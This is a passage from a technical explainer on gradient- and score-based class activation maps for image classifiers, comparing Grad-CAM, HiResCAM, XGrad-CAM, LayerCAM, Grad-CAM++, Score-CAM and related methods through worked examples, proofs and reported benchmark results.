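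Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game as a test of such maps. A method is given the correct class and scores a hit if the brightest point of its heatmap lies on an object of that class. Selvaraju and colleagues made the game harder by computing maps for the network's five highest-scoring classes, some of which might not be in the image. They rejected a class if the peak of its map was below a threshold, and counted the rejection as a hit if the class was absent. In this version, Grad-CAM was right in 70.58% of cases, compared with 60.30% for c-MWP.

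This result combines two abilities, locating a class and recognising that it is absent, so a method can score without pointing at anything. It's also unclear which network produced the result, because the paper's main text names GoogLeNet and the appendix names VGG-16. If it was GoogLeNet, which has a pooled head, CAM would have pointed to the same places as Grad-CAM.

### Tests with crowd workers

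Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people can tell which class a visual explanation is for. They chose PASCAL images containing exactly two object categories, showed 43 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers an explanation for one of the categories without the original photograph, and asked which of the two it depicted. There were 90 image-category pairs, each explained in four ways, with nine answers per explanation.

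Workers chose correctly in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. Multiplying Deconvolution pictures by the Grad-CAM map raised accuracy from 53.33% to 60.37%. Guessing would give 50%, so the best result is only about 11 points above chance, and Guided Backpropagation did worse than chance. The sample was also small. If workers tend to agree about the same picture, the effective sample size for each method is closer to the 90 pairs than to the 810 answers, and the standard error is about five points. The workers did not see plain Grad-CAM heatmaps, so the test did not evaluate those directly.

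In a second experiment, 54 workers compared explanations from AlexNet and VGG-16 for images that both had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16, the more accurate network. The average was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that explanations can help people trust the better model. But the workers already preferred VGG-16 with Guided Backpropagation alone, and with only two networks they may have been responding to something else, such as how clean VGG-16's pictures looked.

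### Maps for wrong predictions

Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to investigate errors, including those of a classifier that relied on faces and hair to distinguish nurses from doctors. In another demonstration, they altered the cat and dog photograph imperceptibly until VGG-16 assigned "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probabilities of "boxer" and "tiger cat" were almost zero, but the maps for these classes still highlighted the correct animals.

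They interpret this as robustness to adversarial noise. It also shows why reading heatmaps without the scores is risky, since a user who saw only the map for "boxer" would not know that the network had ruled the class out. The map for "airliner" seemed to highlight the background, which does little to explain how the alteration fooled the network.

### Agreement with occlusion

To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps with the effects of occlusion. They covered patches of an image and recorded how much the class score changed. Then they ranked the patches by this effect and by their brightness in the heatmap, and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. These are the averages over 2,510 PASCAL images:

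| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than earlier methods, but a correlation of 0.254 is weak evidence for this. It means that one ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many patches that changed the score were dim in the heatmap, or many bright patches had little effect on the score.

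The occlusion map is also an imperfect reference, because it depends on the size of the covered patch, and the network may react to the cover itself as well as to the loss of what it hides. In the 2016 version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide on an example image and preferred 35 pixels as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. They were judging how the map looked, and a different patch size could change the ranking.

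The comparison with CAM is especially hard to interpret. CAM needs a pooled head, so on VGG-16 the two methods explain different networks, which may account for part of the 0.046 gap. CAM also ranks below both Grad-CAM and c-MWP, even though it splits its own network's score, apart from the bias, exactly into contributions from the cells. A low correlation with occlusion therefore can't show that a map gets those contributions wrong.

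## Keeping the gradient at each position: HiResCAM

In the two-channel example, when the head had different weights at different positions, Grad-CAM gave the first channel a weight of zero, although one of that channel's activations strongly affected the score. Draelos and Carin attribute such errors to the averaging step. Their alternative, High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping (HiResCAM), omits the averaging and multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position. They prove that, for networks ending in a single fully connected layer, the map reflects the calculation of the class score.

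### What a single weight can't express

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single weight. If one cell is three times as active as another in some channel, it gets three times the value in that channel's contribution to the map, however the head uses the two cells. Draelos and Carin point out that a positive weight keeps the sign of every value in the feature map and a negative weight reverses every sign, so the weight cannot change the sign in only some cells.

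A head with a separate weight for every position can do that. In the example, the first channel's gradients are [[2,−1],[0,−1]], so an activation in the top-left cell raises the score, one in either right-hand cell lowers it, and one in the bottom-left cell has no effect.

Averaging also dilutes evidence concentrated in a small area. Suppose a channel with a 14 by 14 grid has a gradient of 1 in one cell and 0 in the other 195. The mean is about 0.005, so Grad-CAM gives that cell only about 1/200 of the product of its gradient and activation. It also applies the same small weight to the other cells, where the channel had no effect.

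Eshghi and colleagues likewise warn that an averaged gradient can miss localised evidence. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) still treats Grad-CAM as a standard baseline, but says the averaging produces coarse maps that miss small or low-contrast features. But part of that problem comes from the small grid, which HiResCAM also uses.

### Multiplying cell by cell

HiResCAM begins with the same forward and backward passes as Grad-CAM, which give each channel a feature map A and a grid of gradients G. The signed map is then

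map = G1 × A1 + G2 × A2 + … + GK × AK,

where × multiplies each gradient by the activation in the same cell. The usual ReLU, rescaling and enlargement follow.

The table shows this calculation for A1 = [[3,1],[0,2]] and A2 = [[0,2],[1,1]], using the gradients from the Grad-CAM example, G1 = [[2,−1],[0,−1]] and G2 = [[0,1],[1,2]].

| Cell | First channel | Second channel | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
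| Top left | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Top right | −1 × 1 = −1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 0 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | −1 × 2 = −2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4 |

The HiResCAM map is [[6,1],[1,0]], which sums to 8. With a bias of zero, the class score is also 8, because the head computes it by adding the same eight products. Grad-CAM's map sums to 4 and gives zero to the cell that contributed 6 to the score.

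Setting activations to zero confirms that the HiResCAM map is right. Zeroing both activations in the top-left cell lowers the score by 6, from 8 to 2. Doing the same in the top-right cell, the brightest in the Grad-CAM map, lowers it by only 1.

The bottom-right cell has a value of zero because its two channels contributed −2 and 2, so deleting the whole cell would leave the score at 8. But the head did use the cell's activations, and deleting only one of them would change the score. A zero in a HiResCAM map therefore means that the cell made no net contribution, and users have to look at the channels separately to see why.

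HiResCAM needs no more computation than Grad-CAM and works with any number of spatial dimensions. Draelos and Carin applied it to three-dimensional scans in *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021). For comparison, they extended Grad-CAM to three dimensions by averaging the gradient over height, width and depth.

### How far apart the two maps can be

Subtracting the Grad-CAM formula from the HiResCAM formula gives the difference between the signed maps at each cell:

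difference = (G1 − mean(G1)) × A1 + … + (GK − mean(GK)) × AK.

The HiResCAM map differs from the Grad-CAM map because each channel's gradient at a position can differ from the channel's mean gradient. Multiplying that gap by the channel's activation at the position, then summing over channels, gives the difference between the maps. In the example, it is [[6,−1],[0,−1]]. The maps are identical if each channel has the same gradient everywhere, as with a pooled head.

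The difference between the two maps' totals has a simple form. Within a channel, the departures G − mean(G) add up to zero. Subtracting the constant mean(A) from every activation therefore doesn't change the sum of the products, which becomes the sum of (G − mean(G)) × (A − mean(A)). This is N times the covariance of the gradient and the activation across the cells, where N is the number of cells. Adding up the channels gives

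difference in totals = N × (cov(G1, A1) + … + cov(GK, AK)).

The covariances in the example are 0.75 and 0.25. They add up to 1, and multiplying that sum by the number of cells, four, gives 4, the difference between 8 and 4.

A channel's covariance is positive if the channel tends to be more active where its gradient is higher. Grad-CAM multiplies every activation in a channel by the channel's average gradient, so its total is too low if the covariances sum to a positive number and too high if they sum to a negative one.

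Two maps with equal totals can still differ in individual cells. Suppose a single channel has an activation of 1 in all four cells and gradients of [[2,0],[0,−2]]. The covariance is zero because the activation never varies, and both maps add up to zero. But Grad-CAM is zero everywhere, while HiResCAM gives 2 to the top-left cell and −2 to the bottom-right one.

### Which heads make the map exact

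HiResCAM's guarantees depend on the layers between the chosen feature maps and the score. The table covers the case where the methods are applied at the last convolutional layer.

| Head | CAM | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one fully connected layer | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| One fully connected layer without pooling | Not available | Not exact | Exact |
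| Any other head, such as VGG-16's | Not available | No guarantee | No guarantee |

With a pooled head, every gradient in channel k is wk/N, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM both give the CAM divided by N, and all three methods produce the same heatmap once rescaled. The cells of the HiResCAM map add up to the score without the bias, while the cells of a CAM have to be averaged to get the same value. Draelos and Carin conclude that HiResCAM and Grad-CAM are alternative generalisations of CAM.

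The proof for a single fully connected layer is almost as short. Such a layer has one weight for every activation, and it computes

score = the sum of weight × activation over all cells and channels + bias.

The gradient at each activation is that activation's weight in the layer, so HiResCAM multiplies the same pairs of numbers as the layer does. It then adds the products within each cell. The score is the sum of all the cells plus the bias, which the map omits, as in CAM. Each cell's value is therefore exactly the amount by which it raised or lowered the score.

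Grad-CAM replaces a channel's weights at all positions with their mean, so its map no longer contains the products of weight and activation that are summed in the score. The map can still be right by coincidence, for instance if the trained weights vary little between positions.

Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for either method with any other head, including those with several fully connected layers. They wrote that they knew of no class-specific, gradient-based method that provably highlights only the locations the model used and works for every convolutional network and every layer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes HiResCAM as restoring faithfulness while making the maps somewhat less smooth, but the claim about faithfulness is too strong for networks with these other heads.

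### Heads with several layers

HiResCAM's total can still match the score when the head has several layers. Consider a head made of weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling, with no biases. Multiplying all its input activations by a positive number t also multiplies the score by t:

score(t × A) = t × score(A).

Differentiating both sides with respect to t, and then setting t to 1, gives

the sum of gradient × activation = score(A).

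This is Euler's theorem for functions that scale in proportion to their inputs. HiResCAM therefore has completeness for any such head, however many layers the head has.

Most networks do have biases. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) show in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* that the score of a ReLU network with biases is the sum of gradient times activation, plus the sum of each later bias times the gradient at its unit. For example, if a head computes ReLU(x + y − 4) from two cells with activations of 3 and 2, the score is 1. Both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM gives the cells 3 and 2, which total 5. The bias of −4 accounts for the difference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes FullGrad, which achieves completeness by adding such bias contributions explicitly.

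Fu and colleagues measured the bias term for 1,000 images in AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ResNet-101. At the last spatial layer of each network, the term was small on average compared with the score, but it was rather large in shallow layers.

They also proposed XGrad-CAM, which gives each channel one weight, as Grad-CAM does, but counts the gradient more heavily where the channel is more active. The weight is the sum of gradient times activation divided by the sum of the activations. Multiplying the feature map by this weight makes the channel's total equal to the sum of gradient times activation, as in HiResCAM.

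On the ImageNet validation set with VGG-16, XGrad-CAM's total differed from the score by 5.1% of the score on average, compared with 30.3% for Grad-CAM. HiResCAM's total is the same as XGrad-CAM's, so the 5.1% must apply to it too. Grad-CAM's and HiResCAM's totals therefore differed by between 25 and 35% of the score on average, which means the covariance term is substantial in a real network.

### Why a correct total isn't enough

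Completeness fixes the total of a map without fixing how the total is divided among the cells. XGrad-CAM shows this in the two-channel example. The first channel's products add up to 3 and its activations to 6, so its weight is 0.5. The second channel's weight is 5/4 = 1.25. The map is

0.5 × A1 + 1.25 × A2 = [[1.5,3],[1.25,2.25]].

The cells of the Grad-CAM map add up to the score of 8, but the brightest is the top-right one, which contributed only 1. Because the head in this example is linear, deleting a cell changes the score by exactly that cell's contribution. These changes match the HiResCAM map, so HiResCAM divides the score correctly.

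When the head is nonlinear, there may be no single correct way to divide the score among the cells, because the effect of one cell can depend on another. Suppose the head is a max pooling over two cells with activations of 3 and 2, so the score is 3. The gradient is 1 for the larger activation and 0 for the smaller, so HiResCAM credits the cells with 3 and 0. But deleting the first cell lowers the score by only 1, to 2, because the second cell's activation becomes the maximum.

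The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, gives a different answer. It averages each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. If the first cell joins first, it adds 3 and the second adds nothing. If the second cell joins first, it adds 2 and the first adds 1. The average is 2 for the first cell and 1 for the second, which also add up to 3.

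Both divisions satisfy completeness. HiResCAM's follows the path that the signal took through the max pooling, while the Shapley value also counts what would have happened without each cell. Which is better depends on what the user wants to know. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) argues that existing CAM methods, including HiResCAM, rely on heuristics and lack a solid theoretical framework. This criticism is much stronger for VGG-16, where HiResCAM's division needs some further justification, than for a single fully connected layer, where the products in the map are the ones that make up the score.

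### Regression, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients

Draelos and Carin compare a network that ends in one fully connected layer to a regression. The convolutional layers turn the image into a list of numbers, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them. The gradient corresponds to the regression's coefficients, and HiResCAM corresponds to each coefficient multiplied by its input, like the amounts of 105 and 50 in the investor example.

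They call regression fully interpretable, but the comparison is limited because an ordinary regression usually has inputs with known meanings, such as age or income. The inputs here are activations of learned filters, often hundreds in each cell, and HiResCAM adds their contributions together. The resulting map shows how much each location contributed, but not which pattern was found there.

Applying the same multiplication to the pixels would give Gradient times Input. Draelos and Carin argue that moving it to a late layer has three benefits. The maps are clean enough to be class-specific. The method also avoids multiplying by the raw image, which they blame for the failure of Gradient times Input in tests with randomised networks. And with a single fully connected layer, the gradients are stored weights, so a program can compute the map during the forward pass and use it in training without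 an extra backward pass. Avoiding the raw image is a reason to expect better results in the tests with randomised networks, but it doesn't replace testing, because feature maps can also retain outlines from the image.

In *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021) raise a similar objection to Grad-CAM by comparing it with Integrated Gradients. They treat the positions of a deep feature map as the inputs and use a baseline of all zeros. If Integrated Gradients samples the gradient only once, at the actual activations, it multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which is the HiResCAM formula. They prove that Grad-CAM is equivalent to this one-sample version only if each channel's gradient is the same at every position.

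Hamilton and colleagues show that Grad-CAM otherwise violates the dummy axiom, which requires an explanation to give no credit to features the model doesn't use. HiResCAM always meets this requirement for cells that the head ignores completely. Changing such a cell's activations never changes the score, so its gradients are zero and so is its value in the map. This holds for any differentiable head, including VGG-16's. It is much weaker than the guarantee for a single fully connected layer, but it suggests a simple test, which is to disconnect part of the grid from the head and check whether a map highlights that part.

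The reverse doesn't hold, because HiResCAM can give zero to cells that mattered. Eshghi and colleagues note that Grad-CAM's average gradient can become weak when a model is saturated, meaning that its output has stopped responding to further increases. HiResCAM has the same weakness because it uses the same gradients. Suppose a head computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) from two activations, x and y, that both equal 1. The score is 1, and it would be 0 if both activations were 0. But the ReLU's input is −1, so both gradients are zero and the HiResCAM map is blank.

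Hamilton and colleagues recommend full Integrated Gradients on the feature maps instead. In this case, the gradient along the path from zero is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each cell gets 0.5 and the total is correct. For a ReLU head without biases, Integrated Gradients takes more computation but gives the same map as HiResCAM. Scaling all the activations together leaves every ReLU and max pooling in the same state, so the gradient is constant along the path.

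### The comparison on PASCAL VOC

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012 to measure how much the averaging matters in trained networks. They had to build suitable networks, because the standard ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 have pooled heads, for which the two methods agree.

They kept the convolutional layers of both networks, already trained on ImageNet, and removed the global average pooling. They added a new convolutional layer with 512 channels and 2 by 2 filters, followed by one fully connected layer. A standard input of 224 by 224 pixels would give a grid of 6 by 6 cells. They trained all the layers on 7,087 images, using only labels for whole images, and computed the maps at the new convolutional layer for the 1,449 validation images.

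The table shows the mean L2 distance between Grad-CAM's maps and the locations that the network used, for some of the 20 classes. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two maps.

| Class | DenseNet-121 variant | ResNet-34 variant |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 2.80 | 3.03 |
| Bird | 2.76 | 2.69 |
| Cat | 2.24 | 2.34 |
| Dog | 1.47 | 2.57 |
| Person | 0.95 | 1.08 |
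| Potted plant | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Sofa | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Across both networks, the distances ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, with a median of about 1 in each. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class.

HiResCAM's distance from the reference map had to be zero whatever the networks had learned, because for these networks the reference map is the HiResCAM map. The evidence that HiResCAM is correct here therefore comes from the proof. The experiment shows that Grad-CAM's maps differ from the exact ones in trained networks, which was not guaranteed, since the weights could have turned out nearly equal at every position.

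The size of the differences is harder to judge. If both maps run from 0 to 1, changing a single cell from completely dark to completely bright gives a distance of 1, but so can smaller changes to many cells. Draelos and Carin do not state whether they rescaled the maps before comparing them. If they didn't, classes with higher scores would tend to have larger distances, which might explain why airplanes, birds, cats and dogs have the four highest values in both networks. They also give no baseline, such as the distance between maps for two different classes in the same image.

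For one example image, Draelos and Carin picked out the 12 channels that contributed most to the Grad-CAM map and the 12 that contributed most to the HiResCAM map. Ten channels were in both lists. The methods used largely the same channels and differed mainly in where they placed the contributions. In this image, Grad-CAM put more emphasis on some channels that happened to cover more of the object, which made the highlighted area larger.

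This fits with the crowd workers usually rating Grad-CAM's maps as bigger and smoother, and with those maps overlapping slightly better with the objects' outlines. In chest scans, the same averaging sometimes made Grad-CAM highlight the wrong organ.

### Limits of the guarantee

The proof applies to the cells of the last convolutional layer, not to pixels. As with CAM, each cell has a wide receptive field, so the activations in a highlighted cell over a dog's ear may depend on the rest of the head or on the background.

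HiResCAM preserves the variation in the gradient between cells. Despite the "high-resolution" in its name, its map has the same number of cells as Grad-CAM's at the same layer, and the enlarged heatmap is just as approximate. Draelos and Carin also allow users to apply HiResCAM to earlier layers with finer grids, but they claim no guarantee for those layers.

HiResCAM has a provable advantage over Grad-CAM only for networks with a single fully connected layer and no pooling, such as the two variants built for the experiment. Few standard networks have this design. ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet, which Draelos and Carin name as examples when they write that many modern architectures end in one fully connected layer, all pool their feature maps first. For the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap. For VGG-16, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM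 produce different maps, but the proof covers neither.

The choice between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can still affect results in practice. In *Through the Static*, Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025) used both methods on networks that classify malicious software from images of its binary code. They masked the areas that the heatmaps marked as less important and trained new classifiers on the masked images. HiResCAM's masks worked better than Grad-CAM's. This is only indirect evidence that HiResCAM's maps were more faithful, because a mask can also improve training by removing clutter that the original network had used.

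For sensitive applications, Draelos and Carin recommend choosing a network to suit the explanation method, either a pooled head with CAM or a single fully connected layer with HiResCAM. The fully connected layer can treat positions differently, but a VGG-16 user would still have to replace the head and retrain.

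## Other weighting rules and how the family is organised

No proof covers Grad-CAM or HiResCAM on a network like VGG-16, whose head has several layers, and researchers have proposed dozens of other weighting rules. All of them multiply activations by a factor and add up the products, so the simplest way to organise them is by where the factor comes from:

- CAM reads it from the trained weights of the classifier.
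- Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map.
- HiResCAM and LayerCAM keep the gradient at each position.
- XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ reweight the gradient before combining it, so that some positions count more than others.
- Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM hide part of the image or the feature maps and measure how the score changes.
- Eigen-CAM uses only the activations and ignores the class.

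In the table, Gk is the grid of gradients for channel k, Ak is that channel's feature map and K is the number of channels. The completeness column covers signed maps for a head made of weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling, leaving out biases. The last column covers a head with one fully connected layer and no pooling.

| Rule | Factor on an activation in channel k | Passes through the network | Completeness | Exact for a one-layer head |
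|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Class weight wk | 1 forward | Yes, as a mean | Needs pooling |
| Grad-CAM | mean(Gk) | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | Only with a pooled head | No |
| HiResCAM | Gk in the same cell | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | Yes | Yes |
| LayerCAM | ReLU(Gk) in the same cell | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | No | No |
| XGrad-CAM | sum(Gk × Ak) / sum(Ak) | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | Yes | No |
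| Grad-CAM++ | Sum of ReLU(Gk) / (2 + Gk × sum(Ak)) | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | No | No |
| Score-CAM | Softmax of the scores of K masked images | K + 1 forward, plus a baseline | No | No |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the score without channel k | 1 forward, K through the head | No | No |
| Eigen-CAM | Channel's weight in the first principal component | 1 forward | No | No |

### XGrad-CAM: the right total for each channel

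Fu and colleagues derived XGrad-CAM's weight, shown in the table, from two requirements, conservation (another name for completeness) and sensitivity. Sensitivity requires each channel's part of the map to add up to how much the score would fall without that channel. They also published a script for checking numerically, for any image and class, that the score equals gradient times activation plus the bias term.

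The example with position-dependent weights has A1 = [[3,1],[0,2]] and A2 = [[0,2],[1,1]], with gradients G1 = [[2,−1],[0,−1]] and G2 = [[0,1],[1,2]]. Removing the first channel lowers the score by 3, from 8 to 5, and removing the second lowers it by 5, from 8 to 3. XGrad-CAM spreads each channel's drop over the cells in proportion to that channel's activations. The resulting map, [[1.5,3],[1.25,2.25]], meets both requirements exactly but still peaks in the top-right cell instead of the top-left.

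A heatmap can therefore have the correct total for every channel and still show the wrong locations, and no other pair of channel weights would correct them. The top-left and bottom-left cells each have only one active channel, so matching their contributions of 6 and 1 requires weights of 2 and 1. The top-right cell would then get 4 instead of 1.

### LayerCAM: only the positive gradients

LayerCAM starts with the same gradients as HiResCAM. It sets the negative ones to zero, multiplies each remaining gradient by the activation in its cell and adds the products across channels. In the example, the first channel contributes [[6,0],[0,0]] and the second [[0,2],[1,2]], so the map is [[6,2],[1,2]].

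The brightest cell is the right one this time, but the map sums to 11 instead of 8. The extra 3 comes from the two negative products, −1 and −2, that LayerCAM dropped. The bottom-right cell is now 2, although its evidence for and against the class cancelled out.

Dropping negative gradients also makes LayerCAM differ from CAM on networks with a pooled head. For the class with weights −1 and 3, the CAM was [[−3,5],[3,1]]. LayerCAM leaves out the first channel and gives [[0,6],[3,3]], apart from a factor of 1/4. On an ordinary ResNet, switching from Grad-CAM to LayerCAM may therefore change the heatmap, while switching to HiResCAM or XGrad-CAM at the last convolutional layer leaves it the same.

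LayerCAM is mainly used at earlier layers, which have finer grids, and it combines their maps with those of deeper layers. Eshghi and colleagues report that a VGG-16 segmentation system using LayerCAM achieved 60.8% overlap with the true segments on the PASCAL VOC validation set and 61.4% on the test set. These figures measure how useful the maps were for finding objects, and a rule can be useful for that without dividing up the score correctly.

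### Grad-CAM++ and the argument that it is mostly a ReLU

When an image contains several objects of the same class, a plain average of the gradient may not reflect the importance of each position. Grad-CAM++ therefore gives every position a coefficient, alpha. The channel's weight is

weight = the sum of alpha × ReLU(G) over the cells.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, simplify the formula that most implementations use for alpha to

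alpha = 1 / (2 + T × G),

where T is the sum of the channel's activations. Alpha is set to zero where the gradient is zero.

In the example, T is 6 for the first channel and 4 for the second. The first channel's only positive gradient is 2, and its alpha is 1/(2 + 6 × 2) = 1/14, so the channel's weight is 2/14, or about 0.14. The second channel's weight is 1/6 + 1/6 + 2/10, or about 0.53. The map is roughly [[0.43,1.21],[0.53,0.82]], which again peaks in the top-right cell. The formula reduces the influence of large gradients, because one position can add at most 1/T to the weight, however strongly it affects the score.

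Lerma and Lucas find several faults in the derivation. It starts by requiring the score to equal the sum, over all channels, of each channel's weight times its total activation, and then differentiates twice to isolate alpha. But one equation per class can't determine a separate alpha for every activation. The derivation also treats the alphas as constants, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides with α held constant, which gives α = 2x instead of the correct α = x. Finally, the derivation replaces the score with its exponential, but the exponential of twice the score would be just as legitimate and would give different alphas.

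Lerma and Lucas also measured the alphas in practice, since a rule with a faulty derivation can still work. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, most of the alphas for a sample image were between about 0.48 and 0.53, and they were similarly concentrated around one half across 10,000 images from ImageNetV2. If the gradient is even across a channel, T × G is the channel's contribution to the score. This contribution is usually small compared with 2 because 512 channels share the score, which may explain why the alphas vary so little in VGG-16 and so much in the two-channel example.

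If every alpha is one half, Grad-CAM++ amounts to averaging only the positive gradients, since rescaling removes the constant factor. Lerma and Lucas call this rule Grad-CAM+. In the example, its weights are 0.5 and 1 and its map is [[1.5,2.5],[1,2]]. They found that some software calls this rule "Grad-CAM". Users can tell which rule a program uses by checking whether it applies a ReLU to the gradients.

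To compare the rules, they multiplied each image by its heatmap, ran the network on the result and recorded the probability of the correct class. They used 4,219 images to which the network had originally assigned a probability above 0.5. The table shows the geometric mean of the probability ratios, where a number above 1 favours the first rule.

| Comparison | Gradients of the score | Gradients of the probability |
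|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM+ against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM+ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Most of Grad-CAM++'s improvement over Grad-CAM comes from dropping negative gradients, but calling it "equivalent" to Grad-CAM+ is too strong when the gradients are those of the score. The logarithm of the ratio between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM+ had a standard deviation of 0.41, so ratios of about 0.7 or 1.6 were not unusual for individual images. With gradients of the probability, the standard deviation was only 0.11.

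Lerma and Lucas also warn that alpha is numerically unstable, because its denominator can come close to zero. Across ImageNetV2, alpha ranged from about −1.4 million to 560,000. This instability matters more at layers with negative activations than for feature maps taken after a ReLU. After a ReLU, activations can't be negative, so the denominator approaches zero only where the gradient is negative, and the rule multiplies those alphas by zero. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) argues more broadly that the ratios and ReLUs in Grad-CAM++ can make its map change abruptly after a small change to the image or the network.

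### Score-CAM: masking the image

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Score-CAM* against using gradients at all, because gradients can vanish where the network is saturated and a channel's gradient-based weight can be a poor guide to its importance. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM gave three channels weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The channel with the highest weight, which responded to an animal's head, raised the score least when they kept only the region it highlighted.

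Score-CAM measures each channel's importance directly:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the image by each enlarged map, which darkens the places where the channel was inactive.
4. Run every masked image through the network, and subtract the score of a baseline image from the score for the class.
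5. Turn the K results into weights that sum to 1 with a softmax, and use them to add up the original feature maps.

In the example, the masks before enlargement are [[1,0.33],[0,0.67]] and [[0,1],[0.5,0.5]]. The weights depend on how the whole network responds to the masked images, so they cannot be computed from the feature maps and gradients alone.

Subtracting the baseline's score doesn't change the softmax weights, because it shifts all K results equally. With the softmax, a channel whose masked image scores 3 points higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight. The softmax also makes every weight positive, so when the feature maps are taken after a ReLU, a Score-CAM map never shows evidence against the class.

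Wang and colleagues tested the method with VGG-16 on 2,000 ImageNet images, using the heatmap to choose which half of each image's pixels to hide. The average drop is the mean percentage fall in the class's output, with rises counted as zero, and the average increase is the share of images in which the output rises.

| Method | Average drop (%) | Average increase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.8 | 19.6 |
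| Grad-CAM++ | 45.5 | 18.9 |
| RISE, which uses random masks | 47.0 | 14.0 |
| Score-CAM | 31.5 | 30.6 |

The difference is large, but the test favours Score-CAM, which chooses its weights in a similar way, by masking the image and recording the score. The result shows that Score-CAM finds regions that produce a high score on their own, but not that the values in the map match each cell's contribution to the original score.

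Score-CAM is also slow because it runs the full network once for every channel. Group-CAM reduces the number of runs by combining similar channels into one mask. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2020) uses gradients to discard unpromising channels before masking, and combines information from several layers.

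### Ablation-CAM and the effect of hiding things

Ablation-CAM removes one feature map at a time without changing the image. *FD-CAM* (2022) describes Ablation-CAM's weight for each map as the resulting change in the score. Only the head has to run again, because removing a map doesn't affect the layers before it.

In the example, the weights are 3 and 5, and the map is 3 × A1 + 5 × A2 = [[9,13],[5,11]]. It peaks in the top-right cell, as XGrad-CAM's does. Measuring the effect of a channel avoids problems with gradients, but the map still relies on the assumption that a channel matters most where it is most active.

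Hiding cells instead of channels avoids this assumption. Eshghi and colleagues describe ReciproCAM, which changes the feature maps one position at a time and ran 148 times faster than Score-CAM. In the example, where the head is linear, zeroing each cell in turn gives the HiResCAM map.

If the head is nonlinear, revealing a region and hiding it can change the score by different amounts. *Poly-CAM* (2022) compares weights based on the rise in the output when a region is revealed, the fall when it is hidden, and a combination of the two. Suppose the head takes the maximum of two cells, whose activations are 3 and 2. Revealing the first cell alone raises the score by 3, but hiding it lowers the score by only 1. A rule that only hides regions can therefore miss evidence that appears twice in the image.

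### Eigen-CAM: no class at all

Eigen-CAM finds the first principal component of the activations, the weighted combination of channels that captures the most variation, and displays its value in each cell. In the example, treating each cell as a pair of activations, without subtracting the channel means, gives weights of about 0.92 and 0.38 and a map of roughly [[2.77,1.69],[0.38,2.23]].

This map's brightest cell is the right one for the class in the example, but only by chance, because the map would be the same for any other class, including one that the top-left cell counted against. Eshghi and colleagues consider it an advantage that Eigen-CAM doesn't require a correct classification and still works when the classifier's dense layers fail. Eigen-CAM shows what stands out in the feature maps, which is useful for finding objects but doesn't explain a class score.

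### Rules justified by Shapley values

The Shapley value is a more principled way to set the weights. But the number of channel combinations doubles with each added channel, so practical rules approximate the value.

LIFT-CAM treats each channel as present or absent and estimates its Shapley value with DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activations with reference ones. Eshghi and colleagues report that LIFT-CAM did better than Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on ImageNet samples by insertion and deletion scores, which measure how the output changes as pixels are added or removed in order of brightness. They note that the connection to Shapley values is only approximate and depends on the choice of reference.

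*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* proposes ShapleyCAM, a rule that uses both gradients and second derivatives. The second derivatives measure how the gradients change, which lets the rule account for interactions between activations. But a head made of weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling is linear between its switching points, so the second derivatives of the class score are zero almost everywhere. They add information only if the quantity being explained includes a curved function, such as the softmax, or the network uses smooth activation functions.

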